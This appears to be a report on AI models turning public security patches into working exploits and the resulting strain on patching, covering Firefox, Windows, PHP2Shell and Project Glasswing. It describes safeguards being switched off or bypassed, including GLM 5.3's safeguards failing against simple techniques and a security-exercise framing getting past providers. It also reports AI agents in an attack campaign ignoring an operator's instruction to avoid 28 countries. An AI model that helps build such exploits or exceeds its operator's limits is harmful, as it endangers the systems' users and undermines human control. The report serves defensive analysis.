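Operators also argue that most flaws in industrial equipment don't matter much in practice. Dragos judged that only 3% of the flaws it assessed in 2025 needed immediate action. It said 71% could wait for the next maintenance window or be handled with compensating controls, and the other 27% did not justify any effort. EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026), a press release from another industrial security company, says that only 29 (1.32%) of 2,203 flaws rated high or critical in 2024 and 2025 were confirmed to have been used in attacks.

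Many of these flaws matter little. A password bypass gives an attacker nothing new on a controller that has no password, and a flaw in a controller that no attacker can reach does no harm until someone connects that controller. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), written by a consultant, concludes that owners who cannot patch within three days should concentrate on internet exposure because it is the only timeline they control.

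The low count of flaws used in attacks is less reliable. As with Log4Shell, investigators may have missed attacks, since Dragos found adequate monitoring of industrial networks in only 46% of its assessments. The count also comes largely from a period when attacking a controller took rare expertise. *Cybersecurity's Bottleneck* calls this difficulty "accidental armor", because it protected equipment that nobody could patch.

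AI is making that expertise easier to get. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's Claude helped develop attack strategies against controllers that water utilities use. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) reports that some security specialists expect AI to help both attackers and defenders of industrial systems. Defenders can use it to find exposed controllers and check programs for unauthorised changes, but they still need a technician to disconnect the modem or replace the controller.

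## Firefox and Windows: automatic updates against AI-built exploits

In experiments by Anthropic and the research institute Epoch AI in 2026, AI models built working exploits well before the fixes would have reached most users, even though web browsers and Windows PCs should be where patching has the best chance of keeping up. Their makers employ large security teams, most copies update automatically, and the owner has little to do except restart. Industrial plants, by contrast, may wait months for a shutdown before they can install fixes, and old routers get no fixes at all.

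Firefox downloads each update in the background and applies it at the next restart. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, can also release an urgent fix at any time. Microsoft releases most Windows fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, and home PCs generally install them automatically. Many companies use a service such as Windows Autopatch, which updates a few PCs first, then the rest if nothing breaks.

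### How a fix gives away the flaw

Anyone can compare a program before and after a fix, a technique called patch diffing. The comparison narrows millions of lines of code to the few that changed, and a skilled reader can often work out from those what the mistake was. Building an exploit from that knowledge used to be slow, specialised work.

Patch diffing is easiest with open-source software such as Firefox. Microsoft distributes Windows only as machine code, so outsiders have to work from an approximate reconstruction of the source code, which lacks most of the names programmers use to keep track of what their code does.

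The patch gap also starts at a different point for Firefox than for Windows. Mozilla adds a fix to its public code before including it in a release, so outsiders can study the fix before ordinary users can install it. Microsoft publishes the fix and the update on the same day, so a Windows owner who installs the update immediately can close the gap within hours.

Mozilla tries to make early fixes hard to recognise by describing them as ordinary improvements and leaving out details of the flaw, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*. Mozilla's Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) add in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that the related bug reports stay private until most users have the update. Both precautions work best against attackers who have little time to read Firefox's many code changes, but with AI that reading takes little effort.

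### Exploit times before and after AI

Defenders used to have weeks to install a fix before attackers exploited the flaw. In 2017, the WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in a widely used network product, took about two weeks to appear. Xiao and colleagues also cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit.

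WannaCry is poor evidence of how long it takes to write an exploit because it reused one that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked a month earlier. Most experts attribute that exploit to the US National Security Agency. Mandiant's sample is better evidence, and even there, exploits for nine of the 25 flaws took less than a month.

Recent attacks have come much faster. According to Digital Today, attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and a flaw in a program called Marimo after nine hours and 41 minutes. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) cites Hido Cohen of the security firm Dream, whose team saw an attacker build an exploit for a critical flaw in nine hours and use it against government customers. Cohen said that in most organisations, the people who approve patches would not have met by then.

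People reported these cases because they were fast, so they cannot be compared directly with Mandiant's 25. To measure how much of the speed-up comes from AI, researchers have to give models a fixed set of patches and count the exploits they produce.

### Anthropic's test on 39 patches

Xiao and colleagues did this in June 2026 with 18 patches for Firefox and 21 for Windows.

The Firefox patches all fixed flaws in SpiderMonkey, the part of the browser that runs the JavaScript in web pages. Mozilla had shipped them in Firefox 148 and 149, in February and March. For each patch, the model received the changed code, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of SpiderMonkey from before and after the fix. The researchers removed the test Mozilla's developers had written for the flaw, and the model had no internet access.

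Each model first had to trigger the flaw and crash the program, then turn the crash into an exploit that could run an attacker's code. It had three attempts at each stage.

To prevent false successes, the researchers counted a crash only if it happened in the old version and not in the fixed one. In the second stage, the exploit had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript code should not be able to reach, again only in the old version. A model that had found a different flaw would normally have failed this check, because that flaw would still have been present in the fixed version.

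The Windows patches fixed 21 kernel flaws, each of which let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the computer. The model got only what an attacker would have on the day of the update: the old and new machine code, Microsoft's public notice, and the output of standard analysis tools. It worked on a virtual machine running the vulnerable version of Windows. The researchers reran its submissions on a fresh virtual machine and had another AI model check for cheating.

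| Result | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox flaws triggered, out of 18 | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox exploits built | 8 | 2 |
| Windows flaws triggered, out of 21 | 18 | 15 |
| Windows exploits built | 8 | 0 |

Opus 4.8 was publicly available, though the researchers switched off its safeguards for the test. It triggered nearly as many flaws as Mythos Preview but rarely turned a crash into an exploit. Two older public models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, built one Firefox exploit each, and no public model built one for Windows.

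Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. It built all eight Windows exploits within 18 hours, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation*. They cost $15,700 in model fees, or about $2,000 each.

The updates took far longer. Mozilla took a median of 19 days to release a Firefox fix to users after the fix became public. For Windows, Xiao and colleagues used Autopatch as an example of fairly quick patching in companies. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a company's enrolled PCs, and does not force a restart until day 11.

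The test made the attacker's job easier because the researchers gave the model the security fix and its severity rating, so it did not have to find the fix among hundreds of other changes. The Firefox times also combine the fastest successful attempt at each stage, so an attacker who tried only once would usually take longer or fail. But luck does not fully explain Mythos Preview's results, since it triggered seven of the 18 Firefox flaws in all 50 attempts at each, while Opus 4.8 did so for only one.

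The Windows results also cast doubt on the common practice of putting off patches for flaws with low exploitation ratings. Those ratings are forecasts of what human attackers will bother to do. Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 flaws. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for at least one rated "unlikely."

By November, OpenAI was reporting results on a much larger scale. Its GPT-6 Cyber model reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and built 948 exploits that gave an ordinary user more control, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

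### An open-weight model against the current Firefox

Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, so in June few attackers could have repeated its results. That changed in August, when the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM 5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks it as the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks, level with the best closed models from six months earlier.

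Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM 5.3 against Firefox for Epoch AI. They wanted to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. This might let an attacker steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people signed in to websites.

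GLM 5.3 received much less help than Anthropic's models had. According to Cornelißen, the researchers gave it a copy of Firefox, some simple tools and everything that was public on the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, but it had to recognise the disguised security fixes and choose which to use on its own.

The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions tested, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. Each was the current version for about a week, and together they covered 17 September to 26 October 2026. The model had up to 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest success took about 12 hours. Each successful attack cost roughly $1,000.

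The people at risk in this scenario were running the newest Firefox available, so a company's scanner would have found no missing update on their computers. The remediation figures from Verizon, Qualys and Moody's do not count this kind of exposure because it occurs before the period they measure.

However, a published fix did not always give a model enough to build a working attack. A browser has several layers of defence, and a flaw in the part that displays web pages does not by itself give access to the user's files. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reported that some attacks by AI models failed because they could not get past those layers. Against the most recent versions in the Epoch test, GLM 5.3 needed a second, unpublished flaw, which it found in every attempt.

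So the attacks on those versions combined an N-day with a zero-day. Faster updates would have removed only the N-day, but that still matters because the attacks needed both. Mozilla fixed the zero-day in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, after Epoch reported it. Ament and colleagues expected the fix to make similar attacks considerably harder but did not publish a test against the new version.

The $1,000 figure excludes startup costs. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on model fees for the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. A real attacker would not need all of that, but would probably need some. After that, keeping a working exploit for the current Firefox at $1,000 a week would cost about $52,000 a year, if the model kept succeeding.

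They also spent around $100,000 trying similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser, and failed. They caution that this is weak evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The failure does show that the Firefox result doesn't automatically apply to every well-maintained program.

No provider's safeguards stopped the work, including Z.ai's own. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, and a criminal could describe it the same way. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM 5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch's experience is consistent with this finding. Anyone who downloads the weights and runs the model on their own hardware also avoids the safeguards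 that run on a provider's servers.

### From an exploit to an attack

An exploit does no harm until someone uses it on a real target. Xiao and colleagues point out that attackers also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Neither experiment measured these steps.

Their Firefox test also used SpiderMonkey on its own, so the eight exploits would have needed further steps to reach a user's files. The Epoch test avoided much of this limitation by attacking the complete browser. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run a program on the computer. An attacker would first have to get in some other way, such as with a stolen password or an infected email attachment.

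The remaining steps protect some products more than others. To use a Firefox exploit, an attacker has to get people to visit a particular web page, and each victim adds a chance that someone will notice. An attacker can reach a server that is open to the internet without luring anyone.

An attack on a print-management server used by schools and offices shows how quickly the other steps can be completed. Ezra and Zhang (2026) recount the security company GreyNoise's findings in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an article for the investment firm a16z. On 31 August 2026, one person set a few hundred AI agents to work on two flaws that had become public four days earlier. The agents wrote the exploits, took a list of targets from an internet scanning service and broke into the first victim in under four hours. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise eventually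 counted 395 victims in 48 countries, about half of them schools.

The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model. They ignored an instruction to avoid 28 countries, so the operator did not fully control them. One campaign cannot show how common such attacks are, but in this one the agents handled targeting and delivery as well as the exploit, so a shortage of skilled people no longer held the attacker back. That shortage may have helped limit the damage from Log4Shell in 2022.

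Others are building tools for the same purpose. Laurente-Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that Google found an AI framework designed to analyse security patches and generate exploits from them.

### What faster releases can shorten

Until the spring of 2026, Mozilla released a major version of Firefox every four weeks, with one scheduled smaller release in between. In May it announced that it would schedule a smaller release every week, starting with Firefox 151. Meehan (2026) wrote in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* that the old schedule could leave fixes waiting longer than necessary. In September Mozilla moved to a major version every two weeks. Google had announced the same two-week schedule for Chrome in March, according to TechSpot, and Chrome now gets weekly updates too.

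Mozilla has kept to the new schedule. According to Releasebot's *Firefox Updates & Release Notes*, Firefox 159.0 came out on 27 October, and a smaller update with a security fix followed on 3 November. Firefox 160 came out a week later.

Anthropic's 19-day median comes from the old release schedule, so the wait should be shorter now. But all six versions in the Epoch test came out under the new schedule, and GLM 5.3 still produced an exploit for each.

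A simple calculation shows why weekly releases help even though attackers can still finish an exploit before a fix ships. Suppose fixes become public at random times, each ships in the next release, and an attacker starts immediately and needs 12 hours to build an exploit.

| Time between releases | Average wait for the fix | Average time an exploit exists before the release |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 14 days | 13.5 days |
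| 14 days | 7 days | 6.5 days |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 3 days |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 3 hours |

A four-week release schedule made sense when attackers needed a month to build an exploit, because every entry in the last column would then be zero. With a 12-hour exploit and weekly releases, the attacker finishes first 93% of the time, but users are exposed for less than a quarter as long as they would be with releases every 28 days.

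The real waits are probably longer, because developers need time to test a fix and may miss the next release. The table also leaves out the time people take to restart their browsers after a release. Firefox has about 200 million users, so if 1% of them put off restarting for a week, two million people would stay exposed that much longer. Cornelißen advises companies to check how long browser updates take to reach their own computers, since some companies hold updates back for testing.

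More frequent releases would not shorten the patch gap for Windows, because the gap begins at release. Weekly releases would let Microsoft fix flaws sooner, but attackers could still start comparing versions on the day of each release. To shorten the gap, Windows computers would need to install updates sooner after release.

Microsoft can already install some fixes without a restart, through hotpatching, so PCs that use it do not have to wait until day 11. A company can also skip the gradual rollout and update every PC on the first day. But companies update in stages so that a faulty patch breaks only a few machines. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update that was not staged crashed millions of Windows PCs. The right pace, as with a pump controller, depends on how soon an attack is likely, and cheap exploits are a reason to move faster.

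### Can vendors hide their fixes?

Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship them. They also advise against publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. For Firefox, keeping fixes private would remove the days when attackers can read a fix that users cannot yet install.

Secrecy hurts open-source projects, which rely on outsiders to review and test their code. It also may not last long. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a case in which a developer found that AI agents could locate a flaw from a rough idea of it, before any public patch existed. Cornelißen mentions that someone scanned a proposed security fix for software written in the OCaml programming language ten minutes after the fix became public.

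Leaks are another problem, because no update schedule can help before a patch exists. In October 2026, news of two critical flaws in PHP, a language that runs a large share of the world's websites, got out before the patch. Ezra and Zhang report that attackers were trying to exploit them on Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix existed.

Keeping the fix private also stops helping once the update is out, because attackers can then compare the old and new programs. Anthropic's Windows test suggests that withholding the source code no longer delays them much.

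### Fewer flaws to patch

Xiao and colleagues think a more durable answer is to have fewer exploitable flaws. Many serious flaws in browsers and operating systems are memory errors, in which a program reads or changes memory it shouldn't. Programming languages such as Rust automatically prevent most of these errors. Other protections, some built into processors, leave the errors in place but make whole types of exploit much harder.

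This would help with the part of the problem that faster updates cannot solve. Fewer flaws would mean fewer patches for attackers to learn from, and an unpublished flaw like the one GLM 5.3 used might not exist. But Firefox and Windows contain many millions of lines of older code, and rewriting the important parts takes years and can introduce new mistakes.

Rust does not prevent logic errors either. The wolfSSL flaw that let attackers forge certificates came from a missing check on digest length, and a programmer can forget such a check in any language.

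## Flaws found by AI in 2026: how many were fixed and installed

By 2 November 2026, open-source developers had fixed 629 (about 12%) of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had found with AI and reported to them. Nobody has published how many computers have those 629 fixes installed. AI has made flaws much easier to find, but people still have to check the reports and write, release and install the fixes.

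### From 23,019 candidates to 75 fixes

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in their own and open-source software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

By 22 May the scan had found 23,019 possible flaws, and the model rated 6,202 of them as serious, meaning high or critical severity. People, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be serious. Anthropic projected that the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, assuming that the rest of the 6,202 would prove serious at the same rate.

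By then, Anthropic had told developers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75 of them. Another 827 had been confirmed, but Anthropic had not yet reported them. Comparing the 75 fixes with the 23,019 candidates would be unfair, because developers had not yet heard of most of the candidates, and many were minor.

Later counts cover flaws of every severity, so the baseline must too. Coopersmith (2026) copied the all-severity totals for 22 May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November totals come from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) maintains.

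| Stage | Serious only, 22 May | All severities, 22 May | All severities, 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | – | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | – | 6,009 |
| Reported to developers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 75 | 97 | 629 |

Across all severities, the share of reported flaws with a fix doubled from 6% to 12%. Over the same months, the number of reported flaws without a known fix tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of those need no fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to developers without an outside check, so those 3,225 may include false alarms.

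The last row counts only upstream fixes, and Anthropic warns that this does not guarantee wide installation.

### Anthropic's three reasons

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes. The first was that it was too early to judge. Its policy generally gives developers 90 days before it publishes the details of a flaw, and most of that time had not yet passed.

By November this explained much less, because the 90 days had run out by 20 August for all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 fixes had been for those flaws, fewer than 40% of them would have been fixed, and some of the fixes must have been for later reports. The 1,596 probably included false alarms and duplicates, so the real share is uncertain, but 90 days was clearly not enough for many of these projects.

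The second reason was undercounting. Some developers fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to find the fix by searching the code with Claude. Some fixes must still go uncounted, though nobody outside Anthropic can say how many.

Anthropic's third reason was that developers were overloaded. They were already dealing with many poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, but that average can only include flaws that were fixed. Qualys' nine-day median has the same problem.

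Developers seem to have fixed the most serious flaws first. By May they had fixed 14% of the serious flaws reported to them and about 2% of the rest. However, nobody had checked about nine in ten of the less serious reports before sending them, so developers may have had good reason to leave them for later.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. The security company VulnCheck found that Anthropic claimed 88 public advisories, but that its public ledger still listed only 27 fixed flaws nearly three weeks after launch.

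Part of that mismatch may come from the ledger's rules. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the ledger lists an advisory only after the waiting period for that flaw has ended. The November ledger had 7,349 entries, each with a digital fingerprint of the finding's details. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check them against the fingerprint, so Anthropic cannot rewrite a finding without being noticed. But outsiders still cannot tell whether an unpublished finding is real or serious. Anthropic also lowered its count of reports between October and November because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates.

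### Companies with access to the model

Large companies seem to have coped better than open-source developers. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 firms that had access to Mythos Preview, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, with 267 Chinese firms. The Chinese firms never had access because Anthropic does not allow them to use its models.

Mosk estimated this equation from six months of data before the launch and six months after:

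log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

Here N is the number of flaws a firm disclosed in a month, and access is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has the model and 0 otherwise. The firm effect accounts for some firms always disclosing more than others, and the month effect accounts for changes that affected all firms. The estimate of β was 0.784, and e^0.784 is about 2.2, so firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms. That is about 36 extra flaws per firm each month, on top of an earlier average of 29.

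The size of the effect depends on the comparison group. Against 26 large non-Chinese firms, β was 0.339, an increase of about 40%, with weaker evidence. Mosk had to end that comparison in May 2026 because some of those firms may have received the model in June. It therefore leaves out the months when disclosures rose most. The Chinese firms are smaller and follow stricter disclosure rules, but a test that set the launch date one year earlier found no effect, which suggests that disclosures in the two groups were not already diverging.

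Mosk found no sign that the extra flaws slowed repairs, using data from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors and records how long each fix takes. The estimates rule out an increase of more than about 13% in the time vendors needed. The share of flaws fixed within 90 days was 28% before the launch, but the data are too imprecise to show how it changed afterwards. They are consistent with anything between a fall to almost zero and a very large improvement.

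Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu also kept up, releasing fixes a median of one day after a flaw became public. But both measures cover only flaws that vendors had fixed and disclosed, so they would miss a backlog of unfixed flaws inside a company. Such a backlog may well exist, since Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month, whereas Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. Mosk accepts that repair capacity may be the limit for undisclosed flaws.

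The study's most encouraging result is that the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, from a starting rate of 1.4%. But both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the flaws the firms disclosed each month within three months of disclosure. If a group of firms goes from disclosing 380 flaws a month to 630, 6.5 exploited flaws drop from 1.7% of the total to 1.0%, although users face as many attacks as before.

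So attackers were not using most of the extra flaws. Fixing them may prevent later attacks, but six months is too short to tell, and Mosk calls the lower exploitation rate "suggestive rather than established". The number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly as much as disclosures did. That code is most useful against systems whose owners have not installed the fix.

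Mosk states the main gap directly: "observing vendor fixes does not show whether or when users installed the patches".

### Why volunteers struggled more

Mosk's results and the complaints from open-source developers are compatible because they concern different people. Microsoft and Google pay security teams to repair their own code. A volunteer maintaining a library has to understand a stranger's report, decide whether it is correct, and fix the flaw without breaking the programs that depend on the library.

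Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, almost three times as many as the open-source projects in Anthropic's scan had together fixed by 22 May. Business customers of a separate Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to companies fixing their own code without going through volunteers.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) splits the cost of a fix into stages, from generating a candidate flaw to reviewing and shipping the repair. AI can make the first stage almost free, but the later stages remain. Suppose generating a candidate costs nothing, an expert paid $100 an hour needs two hours to check it, and 90% of candidates are real. Each confirmed flaw still costs about $222 before anyone starts on a fix. AI can also help with the checking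 and the repair, but the volunteer maintainer still has to decide whether to accept the change.

Project Glasswing may also have increased the workload of organisations without the model. Mosk found that outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. Customers of those vendors benefit if the vendors can keep up with the extra reports.

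### When flaws arrive faster than repairs

Whether they can keep up is a question about queues. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models an organisation with a pool of hidden flaws, a backlog of known ones and a limited capacity for repairs. The backlog stays under control only while

θ × k × λ × U < μ

U is the number of hidden flaws, λ is the share of them that people would find each month without AI, and k is how many times faster AI makes the search. θ is the share of findings that need action, and μ is the number of repairs the organisation can make each month. Better models raise k, and if μ stays the same, the backlog eventually starts to grow.

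In this invented example, a software project starts with 600 hidden flaws, and normal development adds five more each month. Every flaw found needs a fix. The table shows where the project stands after a year.

| Hidden flaws found each month | Repairs possible each month | Known but unrepaired | Still hidden | Total unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 0 | 525 | 525 |
| 10% | 20 | 204 | 216 | 420 |
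| 20% | 20 | 343 | 77 | 420 |
| 10% | 40 | 0 | 216 | 216 |
| 20% | 40 | 103 | 77 | 180 |

Going from 2% to 10% helps because the developers had time to repair more flaws. Going from 10% to 20% without more repairs leaves the total at 420. The only change is that more flaws are known, and a leaked report or a public deadline can bring them to attackers' attention. Doubling the number of repairs makes a much bigger difference.

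If the project adds only five flaws a month and can repair 20, it eventually clears the backlog, and the search leaves it with lastingly better code. The danger is greatest in the months or years before that, particularly if attackers can search the same code.

Faghani adds that an overloaded team gets worse at choosing what to repair, so dangerous flaws go unrepaired while it fixes trivial ones. The paper's simulations of 260 connected systems use assumed values, not data from real organisations. In the results for a network with a few highly connected hubs, doubling repair capacity brought the risk score down to 0.657, whereas dividing the network into separate zones left it at 0.828. These results call for care with Faghani's conclusion that zones can limit the spread of an attack more than faster repair does.

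Judging by Anthropic's own totals, the backlog of unfixed flaws seems to be growing. Between 22 May and 2 November, the total number of reports rose by about 150 a week and known fixes by about 23. Not every report needs a fix, but false alarms probably explain little of the gap, because 94% of checked findings were confirmed.

Clearing this queue would also add to the queue of fixes waiting to be installed. Anthropic reported in May that one Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected its own patch numbers to keep growing. By autumn, Microsoft's monthly releases were fixing more than 1,000 flaws.

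Windows combines its fixes into one monthly update, so an office PC still needs only one download and one restart, even if the update fixes a thousand flaws. But delaying that restart by a week now leaves far more flaws unpatched, and technicians have far more changes to test. Patching software without combined updates takes more work, since each fix may need its own test and maintenance window.

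### PHP2Shell: a race that began before the fix

On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for the two critical flaws that had leaked early. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug* reported that 70% of the world's websites were affected, but that figure presumably counts every site that uses PHP, including any that are hard to attack.

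Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that OpenAI said frontier AI had discovered the flaws before attackers did. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that the flaws had survived for years, and that AI also helped researchers build working attacks and defenders test the fixes. This does not show what tools the attackers used.

The early discovery did not give website owners a head start. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the fixes, while Amazon's decoy servers recorded them only 12 hours before. The date depends on whose sensors one uses, but either way the flaws were zero-days for a short time. Some government agencies and media organisations took their websites offline on 21 October as a precaution, which works only as a temporary measure.

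Attempts to exploit the flaws rose sharply after the fixes came out, but successful attacks seem to have been rare at first (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). In the second week, the security practitioner Adrian Sanabria had seen attacks on decoy servers but no evidence of a breach, and thought none of the publicly available exploits worked. Two security companies apparently had working exploits but kept them private. Successful attacks were rare partly because the flaws were hard to exploit, and that difficulty may not hold back a better AI model.

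There is no good scan of how many PHP servers have the fix. The best attempt is Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, which follows servers day by day as they move to a fixed version. It relies on the version number each server reports, which can be misleading. The official fix for one branch of PHP is version 8.3.36. But a fully patched server running Ubuntu 24.04 still reports 8.3.6, because Ubuntu adds the fix to its older version without changing that number (sonic0002, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). A scanner that goes by version would count that server as vulnerable. An administrator could also wrongly count a server as fixed by checking the version on disk while the server is still running the old code.

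The share that is never patched is hard to count. PHP 8.1 and older versions get no official fix, and many websites appear to use them. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* studied sites built with WordPress, a popular publishing program, and found that more than 20% ran PHP 7.4, which lost support in November 2022. Only about 30% had a current PHP patch. Owners of such sites can move to a newer version, which may break old plug-ins, or look for a fix from their Linux supplier. Sanabria notes that PHP also runs inside old routers, storage devices and office appliances, though these are a low risk as long as strangers cannot reach them.

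Even owners who patched on the first day had another flaw to consider. The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (2026) reported on 23 October that PHP had announced a further flaw, which affected only servers with an unusual configuration. PHP considered an attack unlikely and left the fix for its next routine release. It advised owners to switch off one feature until then.

### GitLab and two cases without a patch

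GitLab, a program that companies use to store and build their software, had a flaw of the highest severity that let attackers run code on the servers hosting it. GitLab released a fix in October. Three weeks later, more than 1,000 servers visible from the internet still lacked the fix and attackers were exploiting the flaw, according to a news report collected in Shadowserver's *Media Coverage*. Shadowserver is a non-profit that scans the internet for vulnerable machines. The report does not say whether AI found the flaw.

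It also doesn't give the total number of exposed servers that had the flaw at the start, so readers can't calculate the share patched. After three weeks, owners would have patched half of them if the total was 2,000, or 98% if it was 50,000. The damage could be severe in either case, because an attacker who controls a company's GitLab server may be able to alter the software the company sends to customers.

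Repeated scans are more useful, as another October case shows. After hackers made supermarket refrigerators in France overheat, Shadowserver counted more than 550 exposed refrigeration controllers of one Danfoss model, and about 350 later that week. The count fell by more than a third in a few days, much faster than owners usually install patches. Many owners probably disconnected their controllers from the internet, which is usually quicker than patching and in this case removes most of the danger.

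In one case, outsiders protected users who would never have received a patch. Time4Popcorn is an abandoned video program whose updater still ran in the background and accepted commands from an expired web address. Anyone who registered the address could have taken over the computers. The Dutch company Eye Security registered it first, found millions of vulnerable devices, disabled the updater and passed control of the address to Shadowserver. This worked because all the devices depended on a single address, and there is no equivalent way to protect PHP users.

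### Replacing weakened cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use.

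A weakness in an algorithm affects every program that uses it, even those that implement it correctly, whereas the wolfSSL flaw was a mistake in one library. Fixing such a weakness requires replacing the algorithm everywhere, from web servers and phones to routers and industrial controllers.

Replacing a cryptographic algorithm is harder than installing an ordinary patch because both ends of a connection have to support the new algorithm. If 80% of devices and 80% of servers support it, and they connect at random, only 64% of connections can use it. For the rest, operators have to either refuse the connection or leave the old algorithm switched on. A router that is out of support will probably never get the new algorithm. If the weakness affects encryption, replacing the algorithm doesn't protect messages that an attacker copied earlier and can decrypt later.

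Unlike with PHP, organisations can adopt existing replacement standards without first learning what is wrong with the old algorithms, and attackers cannot discover the weakness by comparing the software before and after the switch. But because the weakness is secret, nobody outside a small circle can count the affected systems. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what they found, plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, a process that could take almost seven months.

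## US federal patching deadlines: what compulsion achieves

Since November 2021, CISA has required US civilian agencies to fix certain flaws by set dates. By one estimate, the agencies met those dates 63% more often than organisations that were free to ignore them, though the agencies still missed many. In June 2026, CISA replaced the 2021 order with one that allows three days for the most dangerous flaws.

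Both orders are binding operational directives, which federal agencies must follow by law. According to the new order, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), they do not apply to national security systems or to certain military and intelligence systems.

### The 2021 order and the attention it attracted

The 2021 directive, BOD 22-01, created the KEV catalogue. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number, attackers have tried to use it, and a remedy exists. Each entry carries a deadline for federal agencies. At first most deadlines were two weeks or six months, and from spring 2022 most were three weeks. Agencies had to report their progress, but CISA did not penalise those that were late, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

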